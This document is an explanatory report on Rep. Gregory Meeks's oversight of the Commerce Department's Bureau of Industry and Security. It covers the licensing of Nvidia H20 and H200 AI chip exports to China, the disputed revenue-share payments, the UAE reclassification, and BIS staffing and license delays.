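# Gregory Meeks's oversight of the Bureau of Industry and Security on chip export controls

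## How chip exports are licensed and what a ranking member can do

The United States restricts foreign sales of the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes these restrictions, licenses the sales it considers acceptable, and investigates violations. Its authority covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications, as well as some firearms and commercial satellites. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress from both parties objected to its decisions on two Nvidia chips.

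Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, represents a New York district in the House of Representatives. In 2025 and 2026 he was the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. ABC News reported in *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026) that he was due to become the committee's chair when the new Congress met in January 2027.

The two chips are the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under earlier American limits, and the more powerful H200. Meeks and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the ranking member of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), recounted the H20 decisions of April and July 2025 in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* covers the H200 decisions.

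| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | BIS restricted exports of the H20 to China. |
| July 2025 | The administration reversed course and agreed to let H20 sales resume. |
| August 2025 | President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. |
| December 8, 2025 | Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. |
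| January 13, 2026 | BIS announced a rule on H200 licenses for China. |

### From application to shipment

An export license is the government's permission to send a given item to a given buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the section of the export regulations on processing applications, sets out the procedure and its deadlines, all in calendar days. Suppose a chipmaker wants to ship H200s to a company that runs data centers in China.

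BIS has nine days for a first examination of an application after registering it in the agency's electronic processing system. Its staff check that the applicant has classified the chip correctly and supplied the right documents, and they return the application if the shipment needs no license. They may also approve it or notify the applicant that they intend to deny it. Otherwise, they send the file to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy simultaneously. The regulation encourages BIS to decide without referral where it can, but these departments have the authority to review any application, and each decides which types of case to leave to BIS.

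The reviewers look for different things. BIS considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of every party to the sale and any available intelligence. Defense concentrates on goods controlled for national security and regional stability reasons, and Energy on nuclear proliferation. State considers a wider range of concerns, including missile technology, crime control and sanctions. Each department has 30 days from the referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must explain why and cite a basis in both statute and regulation. If a department does not give its recommendation and any required explanation in time, the regulation treats it as having no objection to whatever BIS decides, so it cannot block a chip sale by staying silent.

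Where the departments disagree, the application moves up a series of interagency bodies.

| Body | How it decides | Days to decide | Days to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Its chair decides after considering each department's recommendation | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board, under the Secretary of Commerce | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
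| The President | Final decision | | |

Each step of an appeal requires the backing of a more senior official. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone properly acting in such a post, must sign the request to go to the Advisory Committee. Only the head of a department can take a case to the Review Board or the President, so a Defense Department analyst's objection to a chip sale can get that far only if the Secretary of Defense personally backs it.

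Together with the first nine days and the departments' 30, these stages add up to 90 days, the regulation's limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President. An application can lawfully take longer because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions, while officials check on the buyer abroad, and while a foreign government considers giving an assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. The regulation also sets a 14-day limit for the Operating Committee's decision, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* web page describes the 14 days as an average.

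An approved license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and it may carry further conditions, which the exporter must pass on to the buyer. A false statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke any license without notice. If BIS intends to deny an application, it must notify the applicant within five days of the decision, giving its legal basis and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. BIS can also return an application without action, neither approving nor denying it.

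After chips are exported, the main concern is diversion to a buyer, place or use that the government did not authorize. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the checks available to BIS. BIS can examine the foreign buyer before approving a license, which is called a pre-license check, and can test after delivery whether the buyer is complying with the license, which is called a post-shipment verification. BIS special agents investigate suspected violations, which can lead to criminal or administrative penalties. BIS also oversees the Entity List of foreign organizations that it believes are, or may become, involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests. Exports to them need a license, which BIS often refuses.

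GAO also found that interagency review worked less well than the regulation implies. BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information, which was spread over several classified and unclassified systems. Officials from those departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting anyone. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard provisions. The Commerce Department still accepted GAO's recommendations, including one to consult the departments before changing conditions. This matters for chips because the conditions may have persuaded a reluctant department to agree to a sale to China.

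### The purposes of export controls in law

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Meeks and Krishnamoorthi based their July 2025 letter on the first paragraph of the law's statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811). They quoted two of the law's purposes, which are to restrict exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of U.S. national security, and to restrict exports when necessary to significantly further U.S. foreign policy or to meet international obligations.

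Their quotation omits the paragraph's opening words, under which the government is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary for those two purposes, security and foreign policy. These words show that Congress wanted officials to weigh commercial costs, so an administration that relaxes a control because it hurts an American chipmaker can find some support in the text. The text gives much less support to a control imposed to gain something in a trade negotiation, because it treats economic harm as a reason for restraint and justifies controls only for security and foreign policy.

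Both sides can also cite the rest of the section. Congress's reasons for controls include preserving American military superiority, protecting human rights and strengthening the defense industrial base. Congress also declared that national security depends on technological leadership, that such leadership requires American companies to be competitive in world markets, and that unilateral controls generally work less well on goods widely available from foreign suppliers. The final paragraph allows the government to use its authority under the act only to further all these objectives. Congress did not rank them, so the President has considerable room to decide how much weight to give each in a particular case.

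Meeks and Krishnamoorthi also wrote that they had lost confidence that the administration was following the "rigorous, evidence-based interagency process" that Congress had required. ECRA does require such a process, but in fairly loose terms. Under sections 4814 and 4815 of the U.S. Code, the President must rely on the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, among others, and the licensing procedure must include "appropriate Federal agencies, as appropriate". The detailed steps come from a 1995 executive order, which Congress endorsed only in a nonbinding "sense of Congress", and from BIS's own regulations. A President who made a chip decision without consulting the departments would clearly be departing from the established procedure, but it is harder to say whether this would also break the statute.

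### Why the Foreign Affairs Committee oversees BIS

BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees its work. Rule 14 of the *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) makes the full committee responsible for the activities of the State, Commerce and Defense Departments under ECRA, including licensing policy for dual-use equipment and technology. Chip exports fall under the same rule as arms exports and nonproliferation because selling advanced chips to China raises questions similar to those raised by selling weapons. Since the subject belongs to the full committee, its chair has the main say over whether to hold a hearing on chips.

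ECRA, at section 4821 of the U.S. Code, also requires the President to notify House Foreign Affairs and the Senate Banking Committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the export regulations and to explain the reasons for it. This requirement does not cover individual licenses.

### What a ranking member can do alone

A ranking member can write to the Commerce Secretary at any time and publish the letter, as Meeks did in July 2025. A letter puts the member's argument and questions on record, but it does not alone compel an answer. ECRA makes an exception for licensing information, which the agency must make available to a committee of jurisdiction if either its chair or ranking member requests it.

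Hearings offer a second opportunity, since officials must respond in public. At a hearing on June 12, 2025, Meeks asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, whether he had approved any export controls to give the administration leverage in trade talks. Kessler denied it, and the July letter relied on that denial. Each committee member has only five minutes with a witness, including the witness's replies. Some House committees exempt their chair and ranking member from this limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The Foreign Affairs rules do not, though the chair and ranking member can agree to give selected members of each party up to 30 minutes.

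Any member may also introduce a bill, but the chair largely decides what happens to it. In December 2025 Meeks proposed a ban on selling the most advanced AI chips, including the H200, to countries of concern. The House referred his bill to his own committee, which had not taken it up by January 2026, when the committee considered a chip bill by its Republican chair, Brian Mast. The committee approved Mast's bill by 42 votes to 2, Roll Call reported in *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Mast's bill would require licenses for certain chips and allow Congress to block a license by joint resolution. Meeks supported it but regretted that it did not directly prohibit H200 sales.

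As ranking member, Meeks appointed the committee's minority staff, with the approval of most of its Democrats, and directed their work, so he could investigate without the chair's permission. The chair needed either his agreement or a committee vote to hold a hearing with less than a week's notice. On most other matters, the rules only required the chair to consult him, and the chair could disregard his advice.

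### What needs the chair or a majority

The chair calls hearings and sets the committee's business. Under House rules, three members can ask for a special meeting on a specific matter, but if the chair does not schedule it, only a majority of the committee can force one. The minority has a right to choose witnesses for at least one day of a hearing if most of its members request this before the hearing ends. That right is of little use if the chair declines to hold a hearing.

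The chair can issue a subpoena, which legally compels testimony or documents, alone after consulting the ranking member. Any other subpoena requires a majority vote with a majority of the committee present. A ranking member can force such a vote, which makes the other side take a public position. Meeks did this in March 2026 on a matter unrelated to chips, seeking testimony from Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner about the diplomacy that preceded the war in Iran. In a statement his office released afterward, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Forces Vote to Compel Kushner, Witkoff* (2026), Meeks accused Mast of refusing to hold a single public hearing on Iran with top administration officials.

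Mast's inquiry into Nvidia shows how much more a chair can do. On December 1, 2026, he and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the select committee on the CCP, questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath in a closed session. They published the transcript three days later, as announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Meeks also took part in the questioning. He told ABC News that he had asked Huang to make Nvidia's employees and records available to the committee in 2027, and perhaps to appear again, and that Huang had agreed. House committees adopt new rules at the start of each Congress, but if Foreign Affairs keeps its current subpoena rule, Meeks as chair will be able to subpoena those records even if Nvidia later refuses to provide them.

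## The dispute over using export controls as trade leverage

In the spring of 2025, Chinese export restrictions left American manufacturers struggling to get rare earths, the metals used in high-performance magnets. Between talks with China in Geneva in May and London in June, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of jet engine parts, chip-design software and ethane. The think tank CSIS's *London Calling* describes these controls as a response to the rare-earth restrictions. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reported that officials did not seem to intend the controls to last, and that Commerce had imposed some without informing other agencies that usually take part. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was open about the purpose, saying on CNBC on June 11 that China had played its magnet card and that the United States was strong enough "to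 annoy you back equally".

### What officials told Congress in June 2025

Two days earlier, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had said that the administration would ease controls on some semiconductors if China released rare earths, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025). He excluded the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff" and gave the H20 as an example.

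On June 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate subcommittee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths". Asked about plans to give China more access to advanced chips, he said the administration had done the opposite by restricting the H20, which he called "very upper-end" (Export Compliance Daily, *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals*).

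The next day Meeks asked Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he had approved any controls to give the administration more leverage in trade negotiations. Kessler said he had not, and that BIS imposed controls after assessing "what would promote national security and foreign policy interests".

Kessler's answer addressed only the reasons for imposing controls, and did not say whether negotiators might later trade away a control that BIS had imposed for security reasons. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the restrictions of the previous weeks. BIS had told Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, that its shipments posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China. By July 3 Commerce had lifted the software restrictions, apparently as part of the framework agreed in Geneva and London, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*. BIS may have believed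 in the risk and then accepted it to get a deal. But the quick reversal, together with Lutnick's remark, makes the software controls better evidence against Kessler's denial than the H20 control, which was the main subject of Meeks's letter the following month.

### The letter of July 27, 2025

On July 14 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20. Three officials then linked the decision to the trade talks. Lutnick told a reporter that the United States had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets". Bessent called the H20 control a "negotiating chip" used in Geneva and London, and "part of a mosaic" of things each side wanted. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, agreed that it belonged to "the overall trade negotiation", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

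In a letter to Lutnick published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi quoted statements by Lutnick and Bessent and argued that these contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony. They objected mainly to using export controls as a bargaining tool at all. They wrote that Congress had created the controls to protect security, and that an administration that bargains with them signals that other protections are negotiable too. They also warned that allies might doubt American sincerity the next time Washington asked them to restrict their own exports to China.

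Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, argued that allies have less reason to restrict their own exports if Washington may later trade away its restrictions. The United States asks their governments to give up sales of valuable goods, such as the machines that make chips. Padilla added that China had sought for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable. The Hill reported that a group of former national security officials and technology policy advocates warned in a separate letter to Lutnick that the H20 decision would encourage Beijing to ask for more.

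Later events support the warning about Beijing. BIS had issued an "Affiliates Rule" that extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed ones, partly to prevent diversion. Less than two months later, it suspended the rule until November 10, 2026, in response to the trade negotiations, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that the administration might reinstate the rule depending on how the talks went, the Washington Examiner reported in *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. The administration was thus treating a safeguard against diversion as negotiable. Trump had also made a concession on export controls in 2018, when he lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese company ZTE at President Xi Jinping's request. The warning about allies is harder to test, since neither the letter nor Padilla identified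 a government that had refused an American request for this reason.

Meeks and Krishnamoorthi also objected to how Trump had made the decision. They cited a New York Times report that, by the end of an hourlong meeting with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, he had decided to lift the H20 restrictions. They inferred that Trump had not consulted the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. The announcement of the letter, Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration* (2025), presented that inference as part of the newspaper's report. The suspicion is plausible, but Trump could have been approving something his departments had already discussed. Lutnick's remarks suggest that Commerce, at least, was involved.

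Other departments did discuss the H200 sales that followed, but unusually. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Kessler had Teter join an interagency call to present Chinese companies' views on the proposed security conditions.

The July letter urged Lutnick to change course but asked no specific questions, requested no documents, and set no deadline.

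### The administration's defense

The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 on security grounds, telling Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the restriction would last "for the indefinite future". In July Bessent argued that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip. If so, refusing to sell the H20 would cost Nvidia revenue and send its customers to Chinese suppliers without denying China much computing power.

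Lutnick made the fullest case for selling the H20 to China. He called it Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, Quartz reported, and said that the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could build so that Chinese companies kept buying American products. He wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). Bessent was also concerned about Huawei's reach outside China. Fortune (2025) reported that he did not want the company to have a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's program of building infrastructure abroad.

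The research firm Rhodium Group described this reasoning as a move toward a "sliding scale". The previous policy set a fixed limit on the chips China could buy. Under a sliding scale, the limit rises as Huawei improves, because a control that once held China back may later only protect Huawei from competition. ECRA's caution about unilateral controls on widely available goods supports this view.

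The administration could also argue that rare earths are themselves a security interest. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi acknowledged in their letter that dependence on Chinese minerals was a known weakness of the American defense industry. ECRA's aims include foreign policy and the defense industrial base, so a president who gave up a control of declining value to obtain magnets for weapons makers could say he was exchanging one security benefit for another. That argument fits the statute better than a purely commercial one, but Hassett's stated worry was about production at American companies generally.

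The case for selling the H20 depends heavily on whether Huawei can replace it. Even an equivalent Huawei chip would do so only if the company could make enough of them, and Bessent's reported remarks included no production figures or test results. Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican, replied that the H20 had played a significant part in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek. The former officials who wrote to Lutnick denied that the chip was outdated and said that sales to China would leave fewer chips for American buyers.

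Bessent also changed his description of the chip. Two months after calling it "very upper-end", he placed it "four, five, six levels down the chip stack", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025). By then Beijing was reportedly urging Chinese companies not to buy it. Bessent took this as a sign that China feared Nvidia becoming the standard in the country. But Beijing's pressure on companies also meant that it could limit the dependence Lutnick hoped to create.

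### Whether officials misled the public

Meeks and Krishnamoorthi asked why the administration was removing the restriction on the H20 in July if the chip had been dangerous in April. They took Bessent's claim about Huawei to mean that officials had deliberately misled Congress and the public about the purpose of the control, either in April or in July.

Officials might have changed their assessment after learning more about Huawei's chips, so they could have given both explanations honestly. But Bessent was still citing the H20 control as proof of toughness on June 11, so the assessment would have had to change within about a month. He did not mention any new finding. On July 15 he said licenses would depend on a judgment about Huawei's equivalent chip, although Nvidia had announced its assurance the day before.

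Officials might also have had mixed motives. They could have restricted the H20 for security reasons and only later noticed that the restriction was useful in negotiations. In that case, the April explanation would be true and Kessler's testimony would be accurate about the H20. The two accounts are also compatible, since officials would give up little by trading away a control they think is losing its value.

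Neither explanation resolves the conflict between officials' statements in June and July. Just after the London talks, Bessent denied a trade of chips for rare earths, but in July he said the H20 had been a bargaining chip in those talks. Hassett had said publicly that the H20 was not on offer. Transport Topics reported that export controls had not been under negotiation in Geneva, nor had the ban on high-end Nvidia chips in London. Either officials concealed an offer in June, or Bessent and Lutnick exaggerated the H20's role in July to make the reversal look like a negotiating success. This contradiction supports a stronger charge than the one in the letter because it does not depend on anyone's motives in April.

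Nvidia's lobbying is another possible explanation. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. If Huang and Teter persuaded the administration, the trade talks may have been more a public justification than a reason. That would strengthen Meeks's complaint about the decision process and weaken his complaint about bargaining.

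Internal records could help to settle these questions.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| BIS's analysis for the April control | Whether officials discussed trade leverage when they imposed it |
| Dated assessments of Huawei's chips and output | Whether the government's view changed between June 11 and July 14 |
| Instructions and notes for the Geneva and London talks | Whether negotiators offered the H20, and when |
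| Recommendations from Defense, State and Energy on H20 licenses | Whether those departments reviewed the sales before Nvidia received its assurance |

The licensing files Meeks demanded in December 2025 would cover only part of this. The negotiating papers matter most for the conflict between June and July, and a license file would not normally include them.

### The 15% and 25% payments

The 15% deal of August 2025 also covered certain chips that Nvidia's competitor AMD sold to China. Bessent said that the idea was Trump's and that the money could help pay down the national debt, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China* (2025). He also called the deal a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries. Asked whether the deal put a price on national security, he said the H20 raised no security concerns.

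That answer creates a problem under ECRA, which does not list raising revenue among the purposes of export controls. There is little reason to restrict H20 sales if they are harmless, and a payment to the Treasury does not make them safer if they are dangerous. The administration could reply that licenses still help it check who receives the chips, but that would justify conditions on the buyer, not a share of the revenue.

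Six senior Senate Democrats, including Mark Warner and Elizabeth Warren, set out the legal objection to the AI chip deal with China in an August 15 letter to Trump (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China*, 2025). They pointed out that export law forbids fees "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application, and that the payments might also violate the Constitution, which bars taxes on goods exported from any state. They asked the administration to explain by August 22 how it had negotiated the payment, what made it legal, how it would collect the money and what it would spend it on.

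A defender of the deal could argue that the law prohibits charges for handling paperwork, whereas this payment depended on later sales. But the phrase "in connection with" is broad, and the companies were paying to get their licenses. Nvidia and AMD had little incentive to ask a court to decide, since they wanted the sales.

MeriTalk reported that Trump raised the share to 25% when he agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, and said that conditions on the sales would protect national security. A year later Meeks took up the legal objection, according to Shilov's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* (2026). Meeks told ABC News that Teter had stopped the original deal because he considered it "illegal and unconstitutional", and that "they" had then devised a regulation to authorize the 25%. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered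 U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026) reported that Meeks said Teter thought the H20 share illegal, and described the H200 arrangement as a workaround. Huang rejected this description, saying the 25% was "a regulation", not a revenue share or an agreement.

Teter's reported opinion would be significant because it would mean Nvidia's own chief lawyer agreed with the deal's critics. So far, the only evidence for it is Meeks's account. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had not released the transcript of Teter's interview by December 6, 2026, and the summary by the committee's Republicans does not mention the payments.

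An agency cannot authorize by regulation what a statute forbids, so calling the charge a regulation does not settle whether it is legal. The government would need another law to support it, which could be Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act. That section lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Meeks's committee that BIS administers the Section 232 program and that Trump had used it to impose tariffs on semiconductors. If Nvidia pays the 25% as a tariff when foreign-made H200s enter the United States on their way to China, the charge is on an import, and neither the ban on license fees nor the ban on export taxes clearly applies. Critics could still argue that the tariff is in effect an export charge if the seller can ship the chips to China only through the United States.

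Meeks also questioned the timing of Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom project, which he said came a month or two before the H200 decision. Huang testified that the company's discussions of donations and export controls were "completely independent and unrelated". The timing gives Meeks a reason to investigate but does not show that the donation led to the decision.

### Paused China measures and the United Arab Emirates

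Meeks repeated the "bargaining chip" accusation at a January 2026 hearing, this time about the H200, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The White House wanted to keep its flexibility. Roll Call reported that Sacks endorsed a post saying Brian Mast's chip bill would limit Trump's ability to position the United States favorably against China.

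On February 23 Meeks extended his argument to measures that were not export controls. He and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the South and Central Asia subcommittee, wrote to Lutnick about a Reuters report that the administration had shelved several technology security measures before an April meeting between Trump and Xi. The measures would have restricted American sales by the router maker TP-Link, the telecom companies China Mobile and China Unicom, and Chinese makers of electric trucks. The two members asked six questions, published in Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Kamlager-Dove Demand Secretary Lutnick Provide Answers* (2026):

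- Had BIS staff recommended or planned these restrictions, and on what grounds?
- Which actions aimed at China had the department paused or delayed in the past year?
- Who had directed the pauses, and why?
- How long would they last?
- Had senior officials told staff to ignore China and concentrate on other countries?
- Had the department assessed the security consequences of each pause?

They set a deadline of March 6. Lutnick is not known to have replied publicly. In his July 2026 testimony, Kessler said that the BIS office responsible for foreign threats to technology supply chains was focusing on a connected-vehicle rule and would consider other sectors later. That might explain some delay, but it does not show whether anyone ordered a pause because of the summit. Meeks pressed Kessler again about trade leverage at the same hearing, when BIS had gone eight months without adding to the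 Entity List, according to Legis1.

Four days before that hearing, BIS announced that it would move the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from its country groups for proliferation concerns to the group for its most trusted partners. The change made the UAE government and approved companies eligible to receive certain sensitive goods without individual licenses, under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks wrote to Lutnick on August 19 that Commerce had not shown that the risk of diversion to China had fallen. They named G42, an Emirati company, as a particular concern. They did not specify in the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove (2026), whether the exception covers the most advanced AI chips, so the effect on chip sales is uncertain.

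The two members suspected that private interests as well as diplomacy had influenced BIS's decision. They cited press reports that days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm that Trump's sons helped found. Trump later agreed to let the UAE buy advanced AI chips. According to *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026), the agreement covered 500,000 chips, including 100,000 for an AI company owned by the sheikh. These reports describe a conflict of interest but do not establish that it influenced the decision.

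The August letter asked for much more specific evidence than Meeks and Krishnamoorthi had sought a year earlier. Its six questions covered:

- any conversations Lutnick had had with World Liberty Financial or the president's family about export policy toward the UAE
- any request from Trump or White House staff to reclassify the country
- whether State, Energy and Defense had approved the change
- the interagency process, including intelligence assessments and records of dissent
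- the changes in Emirati conduct that justified the decision
- the text of any related agreements with the UAE

Lutnick had until September 2 to respond, and no public reply is known. At the July hearing, Kessler had partly answered the question about conversations. He told Kamlager-Dove that he had not discussed the restrictions with the firm or the family, but he did not answer when she asked whether Lutnick had.

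## The dispute over BIS's staffing, license delays and chip smuggling

Two months before the H20 letter, Meeks had asked whether BIS could police chip exports without more help from other governments. He and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, wrote to Lutnick on May 27, 2025, requesting a staff briefing and written answers by June 5. Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* lists their main questions:

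- What was BIS's policy on taking part in international export control forums?
- How was Commerce coordinating with allies on chips and chipmaking equipment?
- How did it take account of goods that foreign suppliers also sell?
- What more staff, resources or legal powers did it need to work with partners on technology entering China?

They were responding to remarks Kessler made at a closed-door staff meeting that March. He said BIS would end its work in the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council and pull back from other traditional talks with allies. He also planned much more enforcement against China and warned of possible staff cuts, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025). He intended to skip time-consuming formal talks and tell allies which restrictions he wanted. Meeks replied that bullying allies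 while imposing tariffs on them would fail, and would leave the United States with unilateral controls that cause American job losses without constraining China (Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations*).

Meeks and Lofgren proposed small coalitions of countries with large market shares in a particular technology. For chips, that meant adding South Korea, Taiwan and others to the existing coordination with Japan and the Netherlands. If partners could enforce the controls themselves, BIS would not "have to monitor and police millions of transactions alone". The two members also wanted BIS to treat the foreign direct product rule as a last resort. This rule extends American licensing requirements to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Meeks and Lofgren feared that overusing it would lead foreign manufacturers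 to drop American suppliers.

Kessler could find some support in their letter, where they conceded that diplomacy is slow and that Dutch, Japanese and American controls still differed in important ways. But telling allies what to restrict does not provide BIS with inspectors or police in those countries. Some Republicans also wanted closer cooperation with allies. In February 2026 Mast joined Meeks in urging Lutnick and Secretary of State Rubio to pursue it on chipmaking equipment, as announced in Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (2026).

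### Staff losses

By April 2026 BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a 19% drop, according to federal personnel data cited in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by Transport Topics. The office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff.

Export Administration, the unit that writes the rules and decides on licenses, had lost nearly a fifth of its 218 employees, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Bloomberg compiled these figures from LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews. The figures cover only departures, and BIS may have filled some of the posts.

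A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. Even if that is true, BIS lost experience it cannot quickly replace. Nine of the senior officials who left Export Administration had worked at the agency for a decade or more, under presidents of both parties.

BIS received a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement jobs. The agency could therefore gain investigators and still be short of the engineers and licensing officers who decide which sales are safe.

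### How long licenses take

The published figures on delays cover different groups of applications. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the 2025 average for all licenses in a letter to Lutnick and Kessler on July 29, 2026. The survey results come from an announcement by House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats.

| Finding | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
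| Average of 38 days | Fiscal 2023 | All licenses |
| Average of 62 days | 2025 | All licenses |
| Average of 76 days | First half of 2025 | Chip licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK |
| 58% of respondents reported averages above 180 days | 2026 | CSIS survey of industry |

Only the first two figures are directly comparable, and they show an increase of about 63%. The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated the 76-day average from its members' data on both older and cutting-edge chips. The person familiar with BIS's operations said chip sales to allies need a license only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the 76-day average covers unusual sales, some of which may deserve a longer review. It does not show how long BIS takes to review licenses for AI chips in particular or for any sale to China.

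CSIS's survey is much bleaker. In it, 31% of respondents reported waits of more than 300 days, and 78% said processing times had risen significantly over the previous year. But the announcement did not include the number of companies that responded, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part. The percentages also count companies rather than applications, so a firm with a few difficult cases can count as much as one with hundreds of routine licenses. If BIS calculates the official average only from finished cases, that figure leaves out applications still in the backlog.

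BIS also processed fewer applications, with 30,500 in fiscal 2025, down from nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023. The person familiar with the agency attributed the decline partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. The fall in applications could explain much of the decline, but the shutdown could not have affected the fiscal 2025 figure because it began on October 1, 2025, the day after that fiscal year ended.

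One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that a pause on all license processing, in effect in March 2025, had lasted months. Bloomberg examined photos of a licensing officer's procedures document that supported this account. Several people said that Kessler had since insisted on reviewing and being able to veto nearly every license, and that Lutnick often demanded the final word as well. The person familiar with BIS's operations called the account of Lutnick's role false and denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. If applications were waiting for Kessler or Lutnick, new licensing officers would not help much.

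### The Meeks–Issa bill

In 2026 Meeks and Darrell Issa, the committee's Republican vice chair, introduced a bill that would require BIS to decide license applications within 90 days and report more to Congress. It would also order the head of GAO to audit the review process. Meeks said a "massive backlog" was harming American companies, while Issa praised BIS for streamlining regulation and said the bill would give businesses more certainty.

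BIS's regulations already set a 90-day limit. The bill would put a deadline into law, so BIS could not change it alone, and the reports and audit would show how often the agency missed it. The sponsors' announcement does not mention a penalty for missing the deadline. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

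Meeks also wants BIS to examine chip buyers more strictly, and a firm deadline could make that harder. A short-staffed department could miss the deadline and lose its say on a risky sale, or BIS could rush an approval to finish in time.

An application waiting in a queue gets no scrutiny. If BIS cleared routine sales faster, its engineers would have more time to vet buyers who might pass chips on to China. A deadline would be less risky if it came with more licensing staff and BIS could pause it to check a buyer abroad, as current regulations allow.

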